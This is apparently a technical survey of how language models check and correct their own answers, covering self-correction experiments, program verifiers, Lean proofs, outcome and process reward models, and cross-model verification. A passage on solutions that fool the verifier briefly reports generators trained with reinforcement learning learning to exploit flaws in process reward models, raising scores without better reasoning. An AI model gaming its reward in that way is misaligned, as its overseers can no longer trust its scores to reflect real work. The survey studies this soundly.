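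All ten models changed their wrong answers more often than their right ones, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because 88.4% of its first answers were right. Changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 points, while changing wrong ones could raise it by at most 3.5.

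### The cost of repair when the error is known

Huang and colleagues concluded that models fail to correct themselves because they can't judge their own reasoning. An experiment by Tyen and colleagues supports this. When they told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was, it fixed far more of its wrong answers than when it restarted from a random step. But even with the exact location, revising a solution that had reached the right answer despite a faulty step could make the answer wrong.

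In a task about tracking objects as people swap them, restarting a solution from the mistaken step corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and turned 6.7% of right answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that this would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 87%, a rough figure because the estimate of the harm rests on at most 45 solutions.

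Tyen and colleagues also mixed true mistake locations with false ones to see how accurate a verifier needs to be. On most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once about 60–70% of the locations were right. GPT-4's best overall score was below that range, but its accuracy varied widely by task. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step before judging it, it found the exact mistake in 90.7% of the object-tracking solutions but only 10.3% of the logical-deduction ones.

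Tyen and colleagues trained a smaller PaLM 2 model to locate mistakes in four tasks and tested it on a fifth, holding out each of the five tasks in turn. It beat the larger, prompted PaLM 2 in four of the five tests, but its best score was 37.7%. The results are encouraging for training a separate verifier, though the scores were well below what their repair method needed.

### Conditions under which self-correction worked

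Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research published up to May 2024. They found no major study that showed, in a fair comparison, a model improving its answers on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to give itself. On one task, for example, Reflexion's feedback came from checking answers against the answer key. Studies on removing harmful content often prompted the model for harmless text only at the revision stage, although the first prompt could have asked for it.

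Intrinsic self-correction worked when an answer could be split into parts that are easier to check than to produce. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question about where that person was born. Self-correction with outside information worked when a reliable tool, such as a code interpreter, supplied the feedback. Training a model to give feedback or revise also helped, but often took more than 100,000 examples.

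Kamoi and colleagues conclude in their review that the difficulty lies in generating feedback, since models could generally use reliable feedback when they had it. They also expected self-correction to work well on puzzles with easily checked answers, such as Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4's results on that puzzle suggest that easily checked answers aren't enough for self-correction to work well.

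### A sound verifier for plans and puzzles

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's criticism of its own answers with verdicts from ordinary programs. The programs were sound verifiers, meaning they never accepted a wrong solution, and they also accepted every right one. The Game of 24 program evaluates the proposed expression. The graph colouring program checks each connection, because connected points must have different colours. The Blocksworld program simulates the proposed plan for rearranging stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with unfamiliar names for the objects and actions.

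GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. In another test, it received the original question each time, with no feedback or record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
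| Program, right or wrong only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program, first error identified | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program, all errors identified | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Program, 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| Program, 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Majority vote of 15 | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on every task except Blocksworld. In earlier experiments, models tended to accept their own wrong answers, but here GPT-4 often rejected right ones, including 96% of correct graph colourings and 97% of correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It then replaced many of them with worse attempts. It judged colourings correctly 72% of the time, but would have scored 76% by rejecting all of them. Its written criticisms described connections that didn't exist.

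The programs gave much better results, but the content of their feedback usually made little difference. On three tasks, GPT-4 did about as well when told only that it was wrong as when told where the error was. Fresh attempts without feedback worked about as well. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier to choose among them.

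Blocksworld is an exception that their conclusion understates. Feedback identifying the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, whereas 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. A plan is a sequence of actions, so a model told that the fourth action is impossible may be able to keep the first three. In graph colouring, changing one colour to fix a conflict can easily create another.

A sound verifier also can't help with a problem the generator never solves. If every colouring problem had a 16% chance of success per attempt, 15 attempts would solve about 93% of them. The actual figure was 40%, so GPT-4 solved some problems often and others rarely or never.

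In the formula for revision, a sound verifier of this kind has the same effect as an oracle label because it makes *b* zero. Unlike an oracle label, it requires only the puzzle and the proposed solution, so a user with a new graph can write a colouring checker without knowing a correct colouring.

Many tasks have no sound verifier, and *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that this makes it easier to mistake a model for a good critic. For example, nobody can write a program that decides whether an essay is good, so it is hard to show that a model's criticism of the essay is wrong.

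Researchers disagree somewhat about how much planning depends on an outside verifier. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) claims that its prompting method can outperform systems that use an outside verifier. If that holds up, it may show that a generator can improve enough to need less checking, but that would not show that it can check itself.

### Running code against tests

When a model writes code, a test program can run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The result may be a pass or fail, or a trace of what the code did and where it failed.

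Passing the tests doesn't prove the program is correct. Suppose a model writes a function that calculates how many full bags the shop in the apple problem can pack, and the only test uses the original numbers. A function that wrongly rounds up will pass, because 48 apples fill exactly 8 bags. With 50 good apples, it would return 9, although the ninth bag would hold only two. More tests would catch this mistake, though perhaps not others. A correct program can also fail because the test itself is wrong.

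*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) examined how models use feedback to repair code. After one revision, 82.0% of attempts were correct with an up-to-date trace, compared with 70.0% with a pass-or-fail result and 68.7% with either no feedback or an outdated trace. The content of the feedback thus mattered more than in most of the GPT-4 puzzles, as long as it described the current program.

However, the experiment forced the models to keep revising. Only 67.3% of attempts were correct after the second revision with a trace, and 69.3% after the third. By then, 16% of attempts had produced a correct program and then revised it into an incorrect one. Good evidence raises *c* but doesn't make *b* zero unless the system also keeps correct programs instead of revising them. With incomplete tests, it can't always identify them.

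### Proof checkers

Mathematicians can write statements and proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) say formal proofs are easy to check because each step has a single precise meaning and the proof consists of separate units with stated premises and conclusions. Lean's checker confirms that each conclusion follows from its premises, so a faulty proof of the stated theorem won't pass unless the checker has a bug.

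The theorem may still misstate the original question. Lean would accept a proof that (4 × 15 − 12) / 6 = 8, which is the correct reading of the apple problem, but also a proof that (4 × 15 − 4 × 12) / 6 = 2, which assumes 12 rotten apples in every crate. Both equations are true, and only a comparison with the question shows which one answers it. Definitions can cause less obvious errors. In Lean, for example, subtracting 60 from 12 gives 0 if the values are natural numbers, so a careless translation may be easier to prove than the intended theorem.

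Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, used Lean to check an AI-generated solution to an open problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014. In their system, Rethlas, one agent writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language and another looks for mistakes and sends the proof back if it finds any. Both agents used GPT-5.4. A second system, Archon, translated the accepted proof into Lean, and the result passed the checker with essentially no human involvement.

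Archon had to fill non-trivial gaps in the written proof and in the papers the proof cited, so the GPT-5.4 verifier had accepted a proof that wasn't complete enough for Lean. After the formal check, the remaining task was to confirm that the main statement and its definitions matched Anderson's problem. That still takes mathematical judgement, but it is much less work than checking the whole argument.

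Formal checking isn't yet practical for much of mathematics. Lean's main library has more than 267,000 theorems, according to Ju and colleagues, but Barkallah and colleagues point out that formal libraries still lack much of what modern research needs. Formalizing a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance.

Prompted models are a weak substitute for a formal proof checker such as Lean. Barkallah and colleagues cite a finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs. In their own method, a model rewrites a proof as short units with explicit premises and conclusions, as in a formal proof but without the formal language, then checks each unit separately. This found errors more reliably than judging the whole proof at once, in both olympiad and research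 mathematics. But a language model still does the rewriting and checking, so the method lacks Lean's guarantee.

### Retests on newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 has weakened the general claim that models can't correct their own reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports significant gains from both intrinsic and external correction, with steadier results from external methods. The gains were largest on complex tasks, as the formula would predict, because a model with fewer right answers has fewer that correction could make wrong.

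Other studies find less consistent benefits. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated rounds of self-correction didn't reliably raise accuracy, regardless of model size or prompt. A model might correct a mistake in one round and make a new mistake two rounds later. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether self-correction helps depends on the task.

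*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that weaker models in Li's experiments fixed a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did. If that holds for newer models, *c* falls as *a* rises, which makes self-correction harder for a strong model because it has fewer errors to fix and fixes a smaller share of them.

The claim that finding errors is the main obstacle also looks too broad. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested error detection directly, also gave models information about their errors, and found that the main cause of failure varied with the task and the model. On tasks with objective answers, a model's revision was much like another answer generated from scratch, whereas people in a matched comparison benefited from revising.

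Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, found a similar pattern in a more open-ended task. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question needed an obvious but wrong answer and a single correct one, and couldn't copy an existing test item. Three language models judged the questions. The original model then wrote advice to itself about each rejected question and tried again.

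The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Outside judges identified the failures, so this isn't strictly intrinsic self-correction. Only rejected questions went back for revision, so *b* was zero and the score couldn't fall, as with the 2023 oracle labels.

It is fairer to compare the success rates of first attempts and retries. When the models had to invent questions, about 17% of first attempts were valid, compared with about 13% of retries. When they had to find existing trick questions from outside the test, the rate rose from 29% on first attempts to about 44% on retries. Reflection may therefore have helped the models find questions, but there is no sign that it helped them invent questions. A plain retry also did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

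In 85% of failed retries, the model made the same type of mistake as before, but some types were so common that chance alone would have produced a figure of about 75%. Individual cases show the repetition more clearly. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly claiming that it wasn't in the test, and chose it again with the same justification after the judges had rejected it.

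The five models sold as reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, gained no more from reflection than the other three. Such models may already have reviewed their work before first answering. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* points out that asking them to revise measures only the effect of a further review, not what their reasoning training contributed.

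## Verifiers trained as separate models

A code interpreter or proof checker can give a model information it couldn't get by re-reading its own work, but neither can grade an answer to a word problem in ordinary English. The usual substitute is a trained verifier. Its developer has a generator attempt problems with known answers, then trains a model to tell the right attempts from the wrong ones. After training on many thousands of such cases, the verifier can score attempts at new problems whose answers aren't known.

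### Outcome reward models

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K together with a recipe that later outcome reward models largely followed. The dataset has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems, which take between two and eight steps each. The recipe has four stages:

1. Train a GPT-3 model on the written solutions for two passes through the training problems. This model is the generator.
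2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem from it.
3. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Train a second model to predict the labels, for one pass through the solutions.

Stage 3 produces about 750,000 labelled solutions without human review. The generator trains for only two passes over the data because further training makes its solutions too similar, which makes 100 attempts less likely to include a correct one.

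The verifier is itself a language model with a small addition that produces a score between 0 and 1. If *r* is the score and *y* the label, training usually adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

With cross-entropy loss, a wrong solution that scores 0.35 has a loss of 0.43, and one that scores 0.9 has a loss of 2.30. Cobbe and colleagues instead used the squared difference between score and label, and found that the choice of loss hardly mattered. Their verifier gave a score after every token, which mattered more. A version that gave a score only at the end soon began to overfit, perhaps because it could memorise which final answers were correct without judging the reasoning.

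At answer time, the system uses best-of-N with 100 solutions. A generator and verifier with 6 billion weights each slightly outperformed a 175-billion-weight generator without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues compare the benefit to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, the large model had only one attempt. By a rough count, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as one answer from the large model.

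### Process reward models

An outcome label marks a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even when the reasoning is bad. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, describe a model that wrote "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. A process reward model uses the same loss formula, summed over the steps, each with its own label.

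To get those labels, Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Because this dataset was small, they started the process model from the weights of a trained outcome model.

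For the GSM8K test, their 70B generator wrote 96 solutions per problem. Both verifiers chose an answer by weighted vote.

| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both verifiers were much better than majority vote, but the difference between them is too small to interpret. The last column is based on 200 solutions per method, and the outcome model's figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.3%, depending on how strictly one counts the annotators' disagreements. The process model also started with everything the outcome model had learned.

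More surprisingly, the outcome model's step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues found much the same when they looked only at the final step, so the gap isn't explained just by early steps, where a sound step is labelled "wrong" if the solution fails later in a way the verifier can't foresee. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer, so it learned to check steps without being trained to. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

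A system can also use the scores to decide when not to answer. When the process-model system declined the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its error rate fell from 14.1% on all questions to 2.7% on those it answered.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model (the base version of GPT-4) and harder problems from the MATH competition dataset. Human annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave them wrong solutions that the current process model rated highly, because with random solutions the annotators would have spent much of their time on obvious errors. Smaller-scale tests suggested that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

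On 500 test problems with 1,860 solutions each, the process model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of them, the outcome model for 72.4% and majority vote for 69.6%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%. The outcome model's small lead over voting on the exams came entirely from one set of competition problems, and it did worse than voting on calculus, chemistry and physics.

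Human labels on this scale are expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators by also using the answer key to label individual steps. They had a 7B model continue the solution from each step eight times, and counted the step as good if at least one continuation reached the known answer.

These labels are noisy because a model can recover from a mistake. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will, and the wrong step is then labeled good. The alternative is to label the step with the share of continuations that succeed, which would average 0.1 here. *Math-Shepherd* defines both labels but uses the all-or-nothing one because it was easier to train on.

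They sampled 256 solutions per test problem, with these results (percentage correct, where MATH means the same 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues used):

| Generator | Test | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
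| LLemma-34B | MATH | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the outcome model provided most of the improvement. On MATH, it did no better than majority voting with two of the three generators, and only the process model helped consistently. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that this is because GSM8K solutions are short, so a single label for the whole solution leaves the outcome model less to infer.

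### One wrong solution, scored both ways

Suppose the shop in the apple problem sells each bag for $5, and the question is how much money it takes. A model writes:

1. 4 × 15 = 60 apples.
2. 60 − 12 = 48 good apples.
3. 48 ÷ 6 = 9 bags.
4. 9 × 5 = $45.

Step 3 is wrong because 48 apples fill 8 bags, which sell for $40. The scores below are invented but typical of what the two kinds of verifier might give. The outcome model here gives a running score, as Cobbe and colleagues' model did.

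| Step | Process model: is this step right? | Outcome model: will the answer be right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The outcome model's last score, 0.35, is its score for the whole solution. A process model's step scores have to be combined. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is right, here 0.02. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) does the same. The *Math-Shepherd* team takes the lowest score, 0.10. Multiplying lowers the scores of longer solutions. Four steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.81, while ten give 0.60, even if all ten are right.

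In this case, the two verifiers are equally useful for best-of-N selection. A correct competing solution would win if the outcome verifier scored it 0.80, or if the step-level verifier scored every step 0.95.

Outcome and process scores differ in how they help the generator revise a solution. An outcome score of 0.35 indicates that the solution is probably wrong, but not whether the generator misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. The drop from 0.74 to 0.38 hints at where the error is, but the running score is a forecast of the final result and can be low from the first step just because the problem is hard. The process scores point to step 3, so the generator can keep steps 1 and 2 and rewrite the rest. Tyen and colleagues found that this kind of repair worked when they supplied the error's location. In reinforcement learning, a single outcome reward would count against all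 four steps, including the two good ones, while step scores would reward steps 1 and 2.

Neither verifier supplies the correct result, 48 ÷ 6 = 8. Step 4 is correct arithmetic based on a false premise, and researchers differ on how to mark such steps. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-level checking on difficult mathematics, counts any step that builds on an error as incorrect, as Uesato and colleagues did. Lightman and colleagues trained their model only on steps up to the first error, so its score for step 4 would mean little.

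### Verifiers that write before they judge

The verifiers described so far use a language model only to produce scores, not to generate text. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the verifier to generate text. In the simplest version, each training example consists of a problem, a solution, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the correct reply. The score is the probability that the trained model assigns to "Yes". This version performed about as well as an ordinary outcome model, or slightly better.

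In the fuller version, the verifier writes out a check of the solution before it replies. Checks differ from one sample to the next, so the verifier writes *K* of them, *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>*K*</sub>, and averages the results. For a problem *x* and solution *y*,

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

with *K* usually set to 32.

The verifier is trained on example checks that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote for the GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues discarded any check whose verdict disagreed with the answer key, but a worthless check still has an even chance of reaching the right verdict. So they also gave Gemini a solution that had reached the correct answer, which made errors in incorrect solutions easier to find. The verifier is not given this reference solution in training or in use.

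In one example, two streaming services cost $10 *each*, with a 20% discount for buying both. The solution gives a total of $8, but the correct total is $16. An ordinary outcome model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated the correct total, detected the mismatch and scored the solution 0.0015.

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions, and a 9B Gemma 2 verifier trained only on GSM8K chose among them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%. On the much harder MATH problems, where the verifier chose from 32 solutions, accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%.

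Most of the gain from a generative verifier doesn't depend on the text it writes. On a set of university-level algebra questions, Gemini scored 37.9% alone, 50.0% with an ordinary outcome model, and 53.5% with the generative verifier. On elementary mathematics, the two verifiers were half a point apart. The writing seems to help most with problems harder than those the verifier was trained on.

### A second model or better labels

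These verifiers are less separate than the name suggests, because they start from the generator or share its base model. Cobbe and colleagues started their verifier as a copy of the generator, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. Uesato and colleagues' outcome model also began from a trained generator, and Lightman and colleagues built their generator and verifiers on the same base model. The weights diverge during training because the generator learns to write solutions while the verifier learns from correctness labels.

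The *Math-Shepherd* results allow a rough check on whether a verifier helps less when it shares a base model with the generator. On GSM8K, a verifier trained from LLaMA2-70B improved on majority vote by 5.2 points with a LLaMA2-70B generator and by 5.1 points with a DeepSeek-67B generator. On MATH, a verifier trained from LLemma-34B added 1.8 points with a LLemma-34B generator and 1.6 with DeepSeek-67B. Gains were larger for generators that scored low under majority vote, whatever their base model. However, the experiment was not designed to test this question, and the generators had all trained on the same mathematics data, so they may have made similar mistakes.

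The evidence that labels matter is stronger. Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled test with smaller models, using their large process model in place of human annotators. They trained three series of verifiers on identical solutions, using the large model's labels for each step, its labels for whole solutions, or labels from the answer key. When choosing among 500 solutions, the verifiers trained on step labels did best at every training set size, and those trained on the large model's whole-solution labels did better than those trained on the answer key. Every condition used a separate verifier, so only the labels can explain the differences.

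Cobbe and colleagues found that adding a verifier trained on too few problems did not improve on the generator alone. With plenty of labels, even a small verifier worked well. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that the verifier relied on fairly crude signs of a bad solution.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their trained Gemma verifiers with Gemini 1.0 Pro, which judged its own solutions without further training, using the same method of written checks and 32 votes. The Gemma verifiers did better at all three sizes, down to 2B, although Gemini was the more capable model and had written the checks they learned from. Unlike Gemini, the Gemma models had been trained on checks filtered with an answer key.

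The labels used to train a verifier can also be used to train the generator. Uesato and colleagues trained their generator further on its own solutions that reached the right answer, which lowered its error rate with majority vote from 22.3% to 20.2%. Using final-answer labels to train an outcome model instead lowered the error rate to 14.8%, and doing both lowered it to 14.2%. The labels therefore helped more when used to train a verifier, perhaps partly because a verifier also learns from wrong solutions, whereas this generator learned only from right ones.

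None of this requires the generator and verifier to have separate weights. The cleanest test would compare one model trained to do both jobs with a pair that divides them, using the same labels and the same amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues came closest to this test. Training their verifier to write correct solutions too improved its verdicts on every task, though too much solution-writing made them worse. Adding written checks to the training also made the model better at solving problems. Cobbe and colleagues kept two models to stop the generator from overfitting, but thought a single model could in principle do both jobs.

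### Solutions that fool the verifier

Sampling more solutions can lower accuracy when the verifier is weak. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their 6B verifier rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They attributed the drop to wrong solutions that receive very high scores.

A small model shows how this works. Suppose that on a hard problem 2% of a generator's solutions are right, and 1 in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right one. All other wrong solutions score low. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample contains at least one right solution and none of the deceptive ones:

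| Solutions sampled | Chance of choosing a right one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 150 | 82% |
| 400 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

Up to about 150 samples, the main risk is having no right solution to choose. After that, it is having a deceptive one.

The turning point depends on the verifier. Lightman and colleagues' process model kept extending its lead over voting up to 1,860 solutions. Cobbe and colleagues also reduced the damage by letting the top-scoring solutions vote on the answer, which gave a wrong solution with the highest score only one vote. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

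Rejection sampling has a related limit. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that unit tests and language-model judges sometimes pass incorrect solutions, although part of the enthusiasm for repeated sampling assumes that one can continue until a solution is correct. By the filtering formula, a verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of incorrect ones would raise a generator's accuracy from 10% to only 17%, however many attempts it gets.

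Reinforcement learning adds to the risk because it makes high-scoring outputs more common. It can still improve accuracy. In *Math-Shepherd*, training a 7B Mistral model with step scores as the reward raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when an outcome model supplied the reward. But *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence that generators learn to exploit systematic flaws in process reward models, which raises their scores without improving their reasoning. The paper advises against using such models naively as the main reward.

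Developers of reasoning models have partly avoided the problem by training without learned outcome models. In mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, they can use simple rules instead, such as comparing the final answer with a key or running the code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that adding a process reward model makes the reward opaque and open to gaming again, and proposes using programs to check individual steps too. Rules need well-structured reference answers, so for subjects that lack them, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a generative model to compare a free-form answer with a reference. This model still needs a reference answer, so, like the oracle labels in the self-correction experiments, it can't be used on a new problem that doesn't have one.

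### The cost of checking compared with voting

Most of these comparisons give each method the same number of solutions, which favors verifiers that use more compute per solution. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues' verifier needed only 5 solutions to match what an ordinary outcome model achieved with 32. But it wrote 32 checks per solution, so it generated 160 checks to avoid generating 27 more solutions, while an outcome model reads each solution once and writes nothing.

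*When To Solve, When To Verify* compared majority voting with generative verification at equal computation budgets. Majority voting uses the whole budget to generate solutions, while generative verification uses part of it to check them. Voting performed better at most practical budgets across a range of models and datasets. In some cases the generative verifier needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and considerably more to beat it. As the budget grew, the best policy was to increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution.

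This result doesn't apply to all verifiers, since an ordinary outcome or process model takes much less compute to run. It also doesn't cover tasks such as proofs, where voting is impossible because valid and invalid attempts share a conclusion. For short numerical answers, though, a developer considering a generative verifier should first check how much the same compute would help if used for extra votes.

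### Newer labels and harder tests

Learned step verifiers proved less general than the early results had suggested. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that, in the ProcessBench tests, existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general-purpose models prompted to criticise each step. That appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose trained verifiers beat a prompted model. However, their prompted model was Gemini 1.0 Pro, and stronger models were available for the later tests. A trained verifier's advantage over a prompted one may therefore last only until better general models arrive, unless someone retrains it.

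Researchers have responded partly by combining the two designs. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes GenPRM, a 2025 process model that writes an explanation before marking each step, and extends the idea to answers that draw on retrieved documents, where each step must both follow logically and be supported by the retrieved passages. *BioPRM* (2026) trains a step-level verifier for biology lab protocols.

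Writing out reasons doesn't make these verifiers reliable. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three mistakes they make when asked for the first wrong step. In the $45 solution, a verifier could accept all four steps, or it could identify step 4 as the first error instead of step 3. In a correct solution, it could reject a valid step. Only the first mistake raises the false positive rate, but all three would mislead a generator revising its solution.

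Developers have also looked for step labels that are cheaper than human ones and less noisy than those estimated from sampled continuations. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several attempts. RL Tango uses no step labels and rewards a generative process verifier only for whether its overall verdict is correct. Others take their labels from formal tools such as Z3 and Isabelle. *LeanPRM* itself uses the proof language Lean to label steps, then trains a verifier that reads only ordinary mathematical prose. If this works, the verifier learns from a sound checker without needing a formal translation of each new proof. The verifier itself still isn't sound, because it only predicts what Lean would accept.

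Some of the benefit of checking step by step may not depend on training. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a prompted model on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. The model found the flaw in 8 of the 10 invalid proofs when asked about each proof as a whole. When it had to write out every step in more detail and name the source of each theorem, it rejected all 10, but it also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. The results on invalid proofs differed in only two cases, which received extra runs. The model failed to verify one of the valid proofs because it did not assume that a certain group was linear, which specialists in that field take for granted.

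## Checking by a different model

A developer who lacks the labels to train a verifier can instead prompt a general-purpose model, either the generator or a different one, to judge solutions.

The argument for using a different model is that models with the same weights share errors. Some of a generator's mistakes come from gaps in its training, and others come from phrases it tends to misread. A verifier with the same weights has the same gaps and tends to misread the same phrases. A model that takes "12 rotten apples" to mean 12 in every crate when solving the problem will probably read it the same way when checking, and so accept the answer of 2 bags. A model with different weights will also have weaknesses, but it may not misread this phrase.

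Suppose a benchmark contains wrong solutions from many models, half of them misreadings and half arithmetic slips. Two checkers accept these shares of them:

| | Misreadings accepted | Arithmetic slips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Checker with the generator's weakness | 80% | 20% |
| Checker with a different weakness | 20% | 80% |

Both checkers have a false positive rate of 50% on the benchmark. But suppose the generator gets 40 of 100 problems wrong, and 36 of those errors are misreadings. The checker that shares the generator's weakness accepts about 30 of the 40 wrong solutions, and the checker with a different weakness accepts about 10. If each also accepts 54 of the 60 right solutions, keeping only the accepted solutions raises accuracy from 60% to about 65% with the first checker and about 84% with the second.

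A false positive rate measured on other models' mistakes can therefore be a poor guide to how useful a verifier will be. The argument also depends on different models having different weaknesses, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### Self, same-family and cross-family verification

In the largest comparison, Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Twenty-one were post-trained to follow instructions or reason, and 16 were base models. The nine benchmarks covered 3SAT, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, GSM8K, the AIME high-school mathematics competition, everyday knowledge, and three sets of science and social-science questions. They prompted the verifier to act as a teacher marking a student's answer. It wrote out its reasoning and then gave a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

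Lu and colleagues had each post-trained model judge its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models in other families. Verifier gain, the improvement expected from filtering, was smallest for self-verification, slightly larger within a family and largest across families. They show the gains in charts without listing the values, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences.

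The false positive rates also fit the shared-errors argument. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, the strongest in the study, gained almost nothing from self-verification. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more.

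Model family is a rough measure of how different two models are. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model, so some cross-family pairs have a common ancestor. If shared ancestry leads to shared errors, the study may understate the benefit of an unrelated verifier.

To measure difference more directly, Lu and colleagues compared the solutions of 12 of the post-trained models. A separate program turned each solution into a list of numbers representing its content. For each pair of models, the researchers averaged the similarity of these lists across all problems. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Across the 108 cross-family pairs, the gain fell as similarity rose. The gains in the 24 same-family pairs were too small to show a strong relationship.

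A second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigned to the generator's text, gave the same result across families. Within families, higher probability was associated with more false positives but also a slightly higher gain. Neither measure proves that similarity causes the lower gains, because two accurate models often write similar solutions when both are right, and an accurate generator leaves less room for improvement.

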